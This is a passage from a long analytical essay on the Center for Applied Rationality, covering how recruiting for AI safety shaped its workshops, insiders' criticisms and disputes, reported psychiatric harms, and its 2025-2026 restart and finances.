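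She had also talked to a few hundred people who were coming to take AI risk seriously, and guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer enjoy mathematics for its own sake, or wondered whether they could justify buying a cup of cocoa. Others picked someone at MIRI or the Centre for Effective Altruism and assumed that this person knew better than they did which career they should choose.

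One reader thought Salamon's comparison to losing a religion was backwards, because someone who suddenly feels guilty about cocoa has usually found one. A person who has lost a faith needs a new sense of purpose, but a new convert may need someone to question the faith. CFAR mainly offered conversations with people who had been through the same experience and still thought AI risk was real.

Salamon's essay partly supports the critics who see rationality training as a way of drawing people into beliefs about AI, since she says that CFAR reached people who had given up on Yudkowsky's essays or would never have read them. But the nine technical researchers whom CFAR interviewed in 2017 already knew about AI risk when they came, so the workshops can only have changed how seriously they took it and whether they acted on it. The interviews don't cover participants who came to fear AI but never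 took a job in the field.

### An exercise that spread because it persuaded people

Salamon was harder on herself in *Comment reply* (2022), where she tries to explain why CFAR had not got further in developing an art of rationality. She had hoped that caring about AI would keep CFAR to techniques that really improved people's thinking, since only those could help with such a difficult problem. But it would take years to find out whether a technique had made AI any safer, if anyone ever did. She could see much sooner whether it had made people more likely to work on AI safety or to defer to MIRI, and she thinks this often decided which techniques she liked and taught.

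Salamon's main example is "internal double crux", a version of double crux for one person. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They check a proof, accept that the theorem is true, and then argue with themselves until they can also see why it has to be true. In CFAR's exercise, a person holds a similar conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they expect in their gut. Salamon led many people through sessions of about 90 minutes on whether AI risk was real. She gave the exercise a prominent place at AIRCS and the summer fellows programme, in large part because it so often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

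Salamon now suspects that internal double crux often helped the more verbal part of a person's mind to overrule the rest, even when the verbal part was wrong. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After an internal double crux session with her, Bob happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burnt out again a year or so later. His worry was well founded, and the exercise had helped him ignore it. Salamon has several similar stories, but they are only anecdotes, and other people may have used the exercise to overcome a groundless fear.

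Recruiting can damage the teaching of independent judgement even if nobody lies. Suppose an instructor tries two exercises, each with 20 people who doubt that AI is dangerous. After the first, 12 accept the argument that it is because they understand it better, and eight reject it for better reasons. After the second, 16 accept it because they have learned to suppress their doubts. An instructor who wants people to think well should keep the first exercise, but one who counts how many people were persuaded will keep the second. That instructor may sincerely believe the second exercise improves people's thinking, because it led them to a conclusion the instructor believes is true.

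To tell the two exercises apart, CFAR would have had to test people's reasoning on questions where it had no preferred answer, as Keys had tried to do with mainline participants. Salamon had drawn much the same distinction in 2016, but in 2022 she wrote that she had endorsed the right slogans and responded to the wrong results. The exercise is also hard to reconcile with her promise about hidden methods, because a guest who knew why it was scheduled would have had good reason to distrust the conclusion it led to.

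At AIRCS, Salamon also tried to make the staff look impressive. Most of MIRI's research was secret by then, so participants could not judge it directly, and she wanted them to infer its quality from how well the staff could think. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often kept quiet about her views when they conflicted with MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong or to sound foolish, and she chose some classes for the impression they would make. Recruiting gave her a reason to hide her confusion, whereas a good teacher of reasoning would let students watch her work through it.

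In October 2021 Salamon also said that the way AIRCS used Circling had been a mistake, though it had also brought huge benefits. She thought something quite bad can happen when people open up about their inner lives to someone they need to please. Milchior had made much the same complaint after his workshop in 2019.

One reader of *Comment reply* pointed out that Salamon looked for causes almost entirely within CFAR, which had attempted something extremely ambitious and would probably have failed in some way whatever it did. A former staff member blamed a lack of systematic research. Colleagues had believed that smoother operations would free time for developing the curriculum, but when operations improved, CFAR used the time to run more programmes. This is a disappointing result for Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant, most of which was for organisational improvements. Another reader had been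 put off CFAR for nearly the opposite reason to Salamon's. This person had expected it to study carefully what stops people from working on existential risk, but nobody there could explain how the work was supposed to help.

Salamon mentions an exception to her argument. Some of the programmes for MIRI's researchers did test techniques against a real problem, because a researcher who was stuck could tell whether an exercise helped. Focusing, the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's method of attending to a vague feeling until one can put it into words, was one technique that gained credibility this way. Salamon says that Edward Kmett, the programmer who enjoyed AIRCS so much, used it to make a small breakthrough on something that had held him up for a while. So although recruiting people to work on AI distorted CFAR's teaching, the work itself sometimes improved it.

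### "What careers should I go into?"

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon examines a conversation she often had at AIRCS. A participant, whom she calls Alec, asks her which careers would help with AI risk. In one version, she answers honestly that she isn't sure, mentions a few groups that are hiring, and recommends he try to form his own picture of the problem. Alec is visibly frustrated and wonders why he signed up. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organisations. Alec is satisfied, but Salamon feels vaguely dirty afterwards.

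Salamon came to think that she and Alec had been having two different conversations. She uses "narrative syncing" for statements whose main purpose is to coordinate a group, such as "the seminar is at three on Wednesdays" or "we don't shout around here", though they can look just like statements about the outside world. Alec wanted to know which careers would make people at MIRI and in effective altruism regard him as one of them, although his question sounded like a request for a fact about careers. Salamon's honest answer did not address what he wanted to know. The other answer did, and it made her partly responsible for a choice that he believed he was basing on information.

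Treating a claim about the world as a sign of membership also leads people who doubt it to keep quiet. If "machine learning is the way to help" means only "this is what we do here", a newcomer with a good argument against it will seem disloyal instead of useful. Salamon says she should have told Alec that the group had no approved answer, offered her own opinion as an opinion, and warned him that others would disagree. This would still be an attempt to set a group norm, as she admits, but an open one.

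Another commenter thought that such confusion was uncommon and did little harm. The commenter gave the example of a go club, where the members' advice on how to improve will make you a better player and also more like them, so it hardly matters which you wanted. This is a good argument when people can test advice by playing, but Alec would have needed years to find out whether a career in machine learning had reduced AI risk, and even then he might not have known. He was also asking someone whose workshop helped decide whom MIRI hired.

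Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had attended CFAR events and worked with Salamon, describes in *Dangers of deference* (2022) what can happen when many people behave like Alec. The essay is about deference in general and does not name CFAR. Benson-Tilsen accepts that people often have to rely on those who know more, but argues that someone who copies a conclusion without the reasons behind it cannot tell how to act on it in detail or when new evidence should change it. They also have less motive to look for evidence, since they will defer anyway. If the person they copy is putting on a front for outsiders, they may sincerely adopt it.

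Deference also makes a group look more certain than it should be. Suppose a respected researcher finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if a research direction is promising as if it is not, and nine colleagues adopt the researcher's view without checking it. A newcomer with no prior opinion who consults all ten should put the odds that the direction is promising at two to one, a probability of 67%. But if the newcomer mistakes the ten for independent judges, each opinion seems to double the odds, which reach 2^10, or 1,024 to one, a probability of 99.9%.

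In the 2025 discussion of CFAR's new workshops, Benson-Tilsen applied the argument to CFAR itself, saying that its earlier programmes had often been very helpful, including to Benson-Tilsen, but had also quite often damaged people's thinking because CFAR did not treat newcomers as joint authors of the group's story. Fixing one symptom tended to produce another. Salamon agreed that the problem was hard to fix and said it was the main reason she had taken five years to return to workshops. A reader of *Dangers of deference* had objected that delegating one's beliefs saves enormous effort and probably makes them more accurate, provided that one defers to mainstream thinkers. This is sensible advice for most subjects, but it would have been less useful to someone at a workshop in 2016, because CFAR was trying to help people think about a danger that few mainstream experts had studied.

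### What recruiting did to the staff and the alumni

Salamon attributes much of this to fear. She was scared about AI all the time and felt that she was in an emergency. At workshops she tried to put that aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI. She says this is why she tended to value people for what they could do for AI safety. She was too tired to care about guests who knew how to make things, or who did research in ways that CFAR had never tried. Other leaders in the community judged people similarly, which narrowed the alumni network. She contrasts the network with the readers who gathered around the blog Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011, who she thinks were just as serious without becoming a school of thought.

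Some of her colleagues had different reasons for being there. Leah Libresco Sargeant, an instructor for about a year around 2013, wrote in the comments on *What's going on at CFAR?* that some staff clearly saw the job as the best thing they could do about existential risk. She did not, so existential risk had much less influence on how she thought about recruiting participants or what they should get from a workshop. She used to tell people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She hoped participants would become more comfortable with uncertainty, take more small risks with a good potential upside, and treat conflicting desires with curiosity instead of forcing themselves to do whatever they had argued themselves into. Bob's session with Salamon had already failed by that last standard on the day he felt better.

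Sargeant's recollection is good evidence that the staff, like the founders, had differing aims within the first years. Participants at the same workshop could have had one teacher who was watching for AI researchers and another who was not.

Salamon also steered her colleagues. In October 2021 she wrote that she had told staff different stories about how their work would help save the world, and had adjusted the stories according to how they reacted. She said she had not told them anything she believed to be false, but had withheld information to keep control. She wrote that CFAR's conduct had been far from the sincere attempt to increase rationality that people might have hoped for. She added that nobody had embezzled money, and guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most nonprofits of its size and age. People who had joined to teach clear thinking were therefore making decisions based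 on stories she had chosen for their effect, and this continued after the open debate in 2016 about putting AI safety first.

### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

CFAR's 2017 case studies included Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI in 2015, as one of the successes. In October 2021, four years after leaving MIRI, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She was responding to a former member of Leverage Research who had described how the group harmed her. Leverage was another Bay Area group that combined psychological techniques with plans to save the world. Taylor argued that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

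Her account is mainly about MIRI, but the two organisations were hard to separate. Someone who had worked for about three years at each recalled that they had adjacent offices and shared a lunch table. The same person recalled that most of MIRI's staff had attended a workshop and had at least one "debugging" session, in which someone from CFAR helped them with a personal or psychological problem.

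Taylor describes a place where people believed that the future depended on a few of them. In 2017, leaders became convinced that human-level AI might be close, and much of MIRI's research became secret. She disagreed about how soon AI would arrive, and people tried hard to change her mind. Some discouraged her from publishing a forecast in case it sped up AI development. People treated self-improvement as equally urgent. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. Salamon later told her that this had been some people's plan, but that others usually accepted it if someone did not want to change.

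In October 2017, after leaving MIRI, Taylor had a psychotic episode that involved psychedelic drugs and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric institutions. She acknowledged that not all of them were employees and that it was hard to hold either organisation responsible.

Her most direct criticism of the recruiting is a brief aside that she probably would not have got the job if she had been the kind of person who trusted her own judgement over an organisation's story. If that is true, MIRI was choosing people who lacked the independence that CFAR was supposed to teach. However, MIRI invited Milchior to AIRCS despite his open doubts about its work, though it did not hire him. These two cases are too few to show what MIRI selected for.

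The longest dispute in the comments was about the cause of the breakdowns. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among rationalists, wrote that most or all of the people involved had been close to one of two groups of MIRI's critics, and that one of these groups encouraged both distrust of institutions and drug use. He thought MIRI had been right to be concerned about Taylor's state of mind. He later updated his comment after speaking to the man at the centre of that group, who denied the accusation. The two agreed that a cluster of related cases had occurred in one part of the community, but that the man might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that the man's ideas had contributed.

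Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate whom MIRI funded but did not employ, doubted the comparison with Leverage. She saw much more evidence of bad faith in the account from Leverage than in Taylor's, and thought the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had probably meant well. Someone who had worked for MIRI and CFAR was very confident that the psychological harm at Leverage had been more widespread and of a different kind. This person was close to someone who had worked for CFAR and Leverage. Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered.

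Taylor's description of the pressure on researchers mostly stands after the dispute, but the claim that MIRI or CFAR caused the breakdowns remains unproven. Her case also shows what counts of career changes leave out. CFAR published its case study of her in January 2017, and she left MIRI later that year. A table of people who moved into AI safety would include her without recording what happened next or how she judged the experience. Despite her criticisms, she says that she did some of her best research at MIRI, met many of her friends through it and the community around it, and does not regret choosing it over Google or a university.

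Taylor says that fear kept her quiet for years. A protest in November 2019 added to it. Masked members of a small group that had broken away over what it saw as CFAR's corruption handed out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR at a CFAR retreat. By her account, the camp's staff, not CFAR, called in a SWAT team, and the police arrested the protesters. Taylor thought the group had protested in a needlessly risky way, but the news made her worry about how people might respond to whistleblowers. The protest may help explain why so little criticism from insiders appeared before 2021, but it is not evidence about how CFAR recruited.

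### What people valued in the workshops

When Salamon told people in 2025 that she wanted to run workshops again, a large majority of those who replied were enthusiastic. Two former instructors, Lauren Lee and Adam Scholl, said so publicly. Others were glad to have somewhere to send their friends. Several old friends and colleagues had doubts, and Sabien objected strongly out of concern for participants' welfare.

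Guests have often told Salamon that a workshop was the first time they had made friends since leaving university ten or more years earlier. CFAR had planned for this, and gave guests flashcards for learning one another's names and faces. Some alumni went on to start businesses together, and others met their partners in the community around CFAR. These benefits did not depend on anyone's views about AI. Keys's survey only partly supports these accounts, since it found an improvement in romantic life but not in friendships.

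Salamon also especially values the conversations people had at workshops. She thinks that in ordinary life people tend to explain why a reasonable person might do what they are doing. At a workshop, they often talked about what was really driving them, and for a while they could imagine changing a career or a relationship that they had taken for granted. This openness also made guests easier to recruit, so it is difficult to praise the openness while condemning the recruitment. Much depended on what the listener wanted, and Salamon says she generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. One reader replied that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased, even though others trust them more.

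Some people were grateful for help with AI risk in particular. Salamon heard from many who had avoided the subject for fear of what it would do to them, and who felt able to face it after learning some of CFAR's techniques. A fair number went into alignment research and gave the workshops part of the credit. For them the recruiting was a service, because they already suspected the problem was real and wanted a way to work on it without breaking down. At least one person later told her they had been wrong to think they could cope with it.

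CFAR's ideas also spread well beyond the people who attended its workshops. People across the rationalist and effective altruist communities talk about double crux and trigger-action plans, and alumni have taught the techniques to others, whom Sabien called "grandstudents". Salamon had hoped this shared vocabulary would help both communities keep what was good about them as they absorbed large numbers of newcomers. She also says CFAR's public outreach contributed to some university classes and to Galef's book on clear thinking, *The Scout Mindset*. One reader in rural Spain, who discovered the rationalists partly through that book, later helped CFAR test new classes online. A count of AI researchers would leave out all of these people, who are closer to what Galef and Smith had in mind in 2012.

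Both the praise and the criticism come mostly from people who stayed close to CFAR for years, while the great majority of guests went home and never published an opinion. In October 2025, Salamon guessed that the workshops had probably been good for people on the whole, but that some had suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or tastes that neither they nor CFAR could easily detect. She thought the benefit was clearest for guests who passed through briefly and kept other influences in their lives, which suggests that the workshops most clearly helped people CFAR did not recruit.

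## The restart of 2025–2026 without a recruitment aim

In 2025 CFAR began selling workshops again, with most of the old classes but without the aim of finding people for AI safety. The restart is therefore a test of how much the workshops had depended on recruiting, though a rough one, because Salamon and her team changed the staffing, the prices and some of the teaching at the same time.

### The workshops since 2022

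CFAR had already tried a different approach in autumn 2022, when it held its four workshops in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. In its announcement on the EA Forum, CFAR said it was dropping the "bugs list" and would ask guests what they wanted. It charged nothing because the classes were experimental and because it wanted guests to feel they were building something together rather than buying a product. Money was also easier to find when CFAR planned those workshops. By December 2025, when Salamon wrote *What's going on at CFAR?*, she thought free places for everyone would be imprudent.

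CFAR's next trial was a mini-workshop of about three days in June 2025, inside a summer camp for around 300 people in Berkeley. It charged $750, plus $450 for the camp, and split the time about equally between old and new classes. In September it announced two full-length pilots. It also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to look like the one authority on the subject. Readers complained that saying this in conversation would get blank stares, and Salamon soon allowed "the" wherever "a" was awkward.

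| Dates | Place | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Four workshops, autumn 2022 | Near Prague | Yes |
| Mini-workshop, June 2025 | Berkeley | Yes |
| 5–9 November 2025 | California | Yes |
| 21–25 January 2026 | Near Austin, Texas | Yes |
| 30 September–4 October 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Very probably |
| 23–27 March 2027 | San Francisco Bay Area | Announced on 3 December 2026 |

On its website, CFAR described the November workshop as its first mainline workshop since 2022 and said it had gone quite well. When CFAR announced the autumn workshop in June 2026, it said it had run both pilots. The evidence that the autumn workshop took place is indirect. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, written in December, Davis Kingsley and Preston Greene (2026) compared the workshop planned for March with others "we've been running recently", which suggests that CFAR had held a workshop since January.

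None of these announcements gives attendance figures. CFAR limited each new workshop to about 25 guests, so the three full-length ones since 2025 had perhaps 75 guests in total at most. Salamon had expected to run about four in 2026, but CFAR seems to have run two, compared with the nine it ran in 2014.

### A different aim and a part-time staff

Salamon wrote in December 2025 that the new workshops were not "backchained" from a better outcome for AI or from recruiting people to AI safety. Backchaining means working backwards from a goal to decide what to do now. Guests are meant to try a technique if it interests them and keep it if they like what it does for them in the near or medium term.

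She does not present this as a permanent promise. She plans to review CFAR's principles every three months and to say publicly if she changes her mind about any of them, or if someone with different principles takes over.

She wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and promised a separate post on them within about a day. Her other remarks suggest that the connection is looser than before. In the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, she says she is no longer in "emergency mode" about AI, and now tries to enjoy people's company, be helpful and see where things go. She also hopes that a habit of trusting their own judgement might make rationalists less inclined to help AI companies.

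Training that makes people better at pursuing their goals will help some of them pursue goals that the instructors fear, and an organisation that has stopped steering participants can do little about it. One former participant commented on the September announcement that a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to start learning how to contribute to AI capabilities, the work of making AI more powerful. They had enjoyed the workshop but now thought this result was bad.

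All the instructors now work very part-time and are paid by the hour, whereas full-time staff did most of the teaching before 2020. Salamon compares the old team to a travelling band, often exhausted and having intense personal conversations in one place after another because the show had to go on. She thinks part-time work is healthier. It also makes it easier for people to ask whether CFAR should change course or close, since their income and sense of purpose no longer depend on it. CFAR lists eight people on the team, including Salamon as executive director. She was considering bringing back Smith, her co-founder, although CFAR had said seven years earlier that he would not hold any further staff or volunteer role. She announced this in the fundraising post so that anyone who objected could decide not to donate.

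Jack Carroll, who taught at both the old and the new workshops, gave the clearest description of what changed for the staff. Carroll used to hide as much as possible outside of class, feeling obliged to represent CFAR and its impressive skills to the guests. In November, Carroll no longer felt that pressure and found it easy to like people: "I'm not trying to sell anything." Carroll attributed some of this to having become less anxious in general, but the change also fits Salamon's account of what recruiting had done to the old workshops.

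### The new third of the curriculum

About two-thirds of the material is old, including trigger-action plans, the inner simulator, goal factoring, double crux and Hamming circles. The bugs list has also come back. CFAR has left out internal double crux, the exercise Salamon had used to persuade people about AI risk. CFAR had already dropped that exercise from mainline workshops shortly before the pandemic.

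The new third is mostly about what CFAR calls "who-ness", a word for pride, spark or the sense of being the author of what one does. CFAR admits that it has no technical definition. The idea starts from some ordinary observations that are hard to explain if people consist only of beliefs and goals. Someone who has worked hard on a project often gains energy when another person notices a detail they cared about. A lack of such energy holds up a lot of useful work more than a lack of time or money does. In November the team taught four classes on this theme:

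- John Salvatier's class on pride;
- a class based on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*;
- Greene's class on question substitution, the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked, in which guests noticed the shortcuts they used to judge each other and then checked their judgements by talking;
- Carroll's class on finding what several situations have in common when you reacted to all of them with unexpected force.

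The best-liked activity was "Questing", which took three and a half hours on the last day. Guests worked in pairs, switching roles about every ten minutes between the "hero", who worked on anything they liked, and the "sidekick", who helped as directed. Salamon says that similar exercises used to leave many people feeling hurried or even attacked, but that this one felt friendly despite the tight schedule.

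A reader asked why CFAR had kept the retreat format when it could have tried weekly courses, individual coaching or experiments with measurable results. Salamon answered that in about 2011, Andrew Critch spent hours trying to teach her his techniques one-to-one, and she could not learn them. She then watched him teach a class and understood them within an hour, partly because she could see people with different minds trying the same thing. She now thinks of the workshops mainly as creating a group in which people think together in a certain way, and no longer mainly as training for individuals, though some of that happens within the group.

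Without a recruitment aim, the workshops are harder to tell apart from their competitors. A commenter who had attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018 named half a dozen other retreats, including the Landmark Forum and the meditation company Jhourney. The commenter had come to believe that people make bad decisions mainly because of emotional blocks, which these retreats try to remove, and asked what CFAR was doing differently. Salamon replied that CFAR was betting on combining careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs with attention to feelings and intuitions. She thought the other groups were much worse at the reasoning. In 2016 CFAR could have said that it was preparing people for the most important problem in the world, which none of the other retreats on the list offered.

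### Whether the workshops can pay for themselves

Salamon expected the fees for the two pilots to let CFAR roughly break even. The fees were on a sliding scale, from $2,000 for anyone who was under 25 or earned less than $75,000 a year to $5,000 for people earning more than $170,000. Adjusted for inflation, even the top fee was lower than the $3,900 CFAR charged in 2012.

The November workshop lost about $28,400, even though CFAR apparently held it in its own house and didn't have to hire a venue. Ten guests paying $5,000 instead of $2,000 would have covered the loss. But CFAR's natural audience is young. Its FAQ gives a median age of 25, so nearly half of a typical group would qualify for the lowest fee by age alone. CFAR has since lowered the scale to between $1,900 and $4,900. It also says in the FAQ that fees pay for the workshop and about half of its operating expenses, which doesn't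 fit the November result and may be left over from an earlier period.

In December 2025 Salamon published a budget for the following year:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four workshops, after fees | $130,600 |
| General administration | $72,000 |
| Bodega Bay house, after rent from other groups and savings on CFAR's own events | $20,000–$50,000 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
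| Total | $247,600–$277,600 |

The figure for workshops is four times the November loss plus $17,000, presumably for the Austin venue. To cover this without donors, CFAR would have had to charge each of about 100 guests roughly $2,500 to $2,800 more than the average guest paid in November, assuming that workshop was full. The lowest normal fee was already $2,000, so the average would have been at least $4,500, close to the top of the scale, unless many November guests had financial aid. Larger groups would help, and in its earlier years CFAR went from 25 guests to 40 once the curriculum was stable. For now it prefers small groups because they make it easier to develop new classes.

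General rationality teaching could not pay for itself under the 2026 plan. Salamon had about $129,000 in hand, enough for around four months, and thought CFAR needed another $200,000 in donations to reach the end of the year comfortably. CFAR also expected to earn about $200,000 by renting out the house for other people's retreats.

Salamon hoped for donations from people whom CFAR had helped, or who wanted a place like it to exist. She was wary of taking money from effective altruists who were looking for a proven way to save lives with it. Donors who gave $200 received a T-shirt with the words "don't believe everything you think". Salamon later reported on the funding website Manifund that CFAR had fallen short of its goal, though she did not say by how much. The donations still helped to pay staff for the 2026 workshops.

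CFAR has not yet shown that it can operate without its former donors. In 2025 it received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from one private donor. It no longer offers AI safety recruits in return for donations, but its largest known support still comes from a few donors, at least one of whom also gave before the restart.

Salamon says that if the new approach cannot support itself, she will close CFAR rather than return to the old one. Before closing, CFAR could sell the house, which would pay for a few years of work at the current modest level.

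### Sabien's warning

The strongest objection to the restart came from Duncan Sabien, the former curriculum director, who had not been in contact with CFAR since leaving in 2019. He wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said he had directly seen that certain staff members did not reliably have guests' best interests at heart, and that they had various agendas, often unstated, of which AI was only one. In June 2022 he had emailed at least one of these people to say that they should leave any such project to others because they had repeatedly caused harm, but he received no reply.

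Sabien thought there had been no such problem for more than 95% of participants. Taken literally, that means up to about 90 of the roughly 1,800 people who had attended by then could have been affected. He argued that people about to make themselves vulnerable would want to know whether the instructors look after everybody, or everybody except the few they see a use for.

Salamon disagreed that there had ever been problems of this kind. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. The mistakes she accepted were about how groups come to think alike. The former staff member who described the AIRCS workshops also said the team had met its obligations to participants.

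Salamon admitted harming some people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that were not set up to handle outside pressure. Most were not guests at mainline workshops. Many desperately wanted to matter to AI safety, including some who felt their lives would count for nothing if they lost a job at CFAR or MIRI. She believes she is better at avoiding this now, but accepts that others may not have grounds to trust her on it.

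Several readers asked Sabien for details. One warned that a vague accusation would cast suspicion on CFAR for years because nobody could answer it. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as his constraints allowed. Without details, outsiders cannot judge whether he saw serious misconduct or behaviour that others would have thought harmless. Salamon's description of how she used to rank guests supports his claim that staff had agendas, but it doesn't show that she hid them or mistreated anyone. Guests' reports that they were well cared for don't settle the question either. Sabien pointed out that most guests would say this even if a small minority had been harmed.

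A similar argument had broken out in 2022 in the comments on the announcement of the Prague workshops. It was about a man whom CFAR had allowed to help at its European camp for school students, and who was later accused of abuse. By CFAR's account, he invited a minor to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, but other staff stepped in and the student did not go. One commenter thought an organisation with this record should not run intensive retreats at all. Another, who still used what they had learned at a workshop five years earlier, thought CFAR had made very bad mistakes but that its workshops could still be worth attending for people who felt strong enough to be choosy about what they took from them.

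Someone who had been invited to recommend guests asked whether there was now a code of conduct or a named person to take complaints. An organiser had already promised to reduce the risks as far as the team reasonably could and to let people decide for themselves. Salamon wrote that CFAR had given up programmes for minors, and that adults should not rely on it to vet the environment especially carefully. She said much the same in 2025. Applicants now have an interview, but it can only be a light check because it usually takes 10 to 15 minutes and is partly for answering their questions.

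### Mania and psychosis

Salamon also gave figures for the most serious kind of harm, full manic or psychotic episodes. She knew of two people who had one during a workshop or shortly afterwards, out of about 1,800 who had attended an event of four and a half days or longer. One was an early participant. The other attended in about 2018 and, during the comfort-zone exercise, tried cannabis that another guest had supplied without the staff's knowledge. Both may have had milder episodes before, the first after reading Yudkowsky's Sequences. CFAR now asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

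Salamon's comparison group was people who had committed to a workshop but had not yet attended. She knew of one episode in that group, because the person cancelled and explained why. She did not claim that the numbers proved the workshops safe or dangerous.

They cannot prove either. The comparison depends on how long people in the second group typically waited, which Salamon does not say. Suppose the groups were the same size and "during or shortly after" covers two weeks. If people waited eight weeks on average, two episodes in two weeks against one in eight would make the rate eight times higher around a workshop. If they waited one week, the two rates would be equal. A single extra episode in either group would also change the result a great deal.

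Both counts are also minimums, because a guest who fell ill at home might never have told CFAR, and someone who cancelled did not have to give the real reason. The total of 1,800 includes some people more than once. The figures also leave out episodes that came years later among people who stayed close to CFAR or MIRI, like those Jessica Taylor described in 2021.

A commenter, Adele, found the whole community strangely incurious about psychosis. Adele argued that psychosis is a failure to tell what is real, so a good rationality workshop ought to protect people who are prone to it, and that if a workshop seems to set off episodes, the organisers should stop and find out why. Adele thought the main benefit of the workshops was meeting people, which CFAR could offer at much less risk. Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours over 15 years trying to understand the problem, and that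 people who ran meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her of similar cases. Someone else compared the techniques to the Linux operating system, which lets experts do more with a computer but is also possible for beginners to break.

By December Salamon had mostly come to agree with Adele. In "CFAR's todo list re: our workshops", she agrees that a real rationality curriculum would leave people less vulnerable to psychosis, and lists this as a goal for the new workshops. She also worries that the old workshops made some alumni easier for cults to recruit, because guests got used to doing strange things with their minds on other people's advice. She hopes that the new emphasis on judging results for oneself will help, but marks the problem as unresolved.

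### What guests made of it

The fullest account by a guest is *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, published in February 2026. Despite the title, it describes the January 2026 workshop on a ranch near Austin. The writer, who had flown in from Australia, found the classes much more useful than reading the handbook alone. For them, looking for a crux worked better with a trusted partner than it had on paper. In Greene's class, the writer realised they had been judging other people's happiness by imagining themselves in the same position.

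The classes varied a lot, and the writer could not follow some of the more theoretical ones. In the evenings, groups of three talked under blankets in a warm cabin, and some people cried. The largest practical gain came during Questing, when talking to instructors saved the writer at least 20 hours on a research problem. The writer thought this was closer to professional advice than to a rationality technique. They could probably have got it elsewhere, but doubted they would have raised the problem in a less open setting. With the flights included, the trip might still not have been worth the time.

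A guest from one of the free Prague workshops had also liked the people and the atmosphere, and valued having time set aside for problems they had been putting off. The guest doubted that the techniques had any special "rationality magic", since they seemed much like those of a time-management course combined with group coaching. The guest suspected that some of the benefit came from the commitment, the expectations and the high price.

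Salamon accepts that nobody quite knows how the workshops work. People seem to wake up a little and notice that they could pay someone to do the ironing, or that their parents will not live forever and now is a good time to call. Afterwards, neither they nor the staff can easily explain what happened. She thinks a workshop is more than a fun party, because alumni often have a skill they lacked before. For example, if the lawnmower breaks on Thanksgiving, when the shops are closed, most people decide that the lawn will have to wait. An alumnus might decide the same, but will usually have noticed that they could phone a gardener and offer to rent a mower.

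She is less sure about some slower kinds of effort. Some of the staff had the impression that the old workshops helped people with quick insights but made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise regularly, work through a textbook or be content in a steady job. In reply, one person reported exercising substantially more after CFAR and another reported using its techniques to keep up an exercise habit, so this may not be a general effect.

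The Austin guest had decided to go partly because of Keys's study of earlier participants, and compared its result for job satisfaction to the effect of antidepressants. When a reader pointed out that the study had no control group, the guest agreed and suggested comparing workshop participants with people at an ordinary rationalist gathering, to find out whether the classes add anything beyond a few days in good company.
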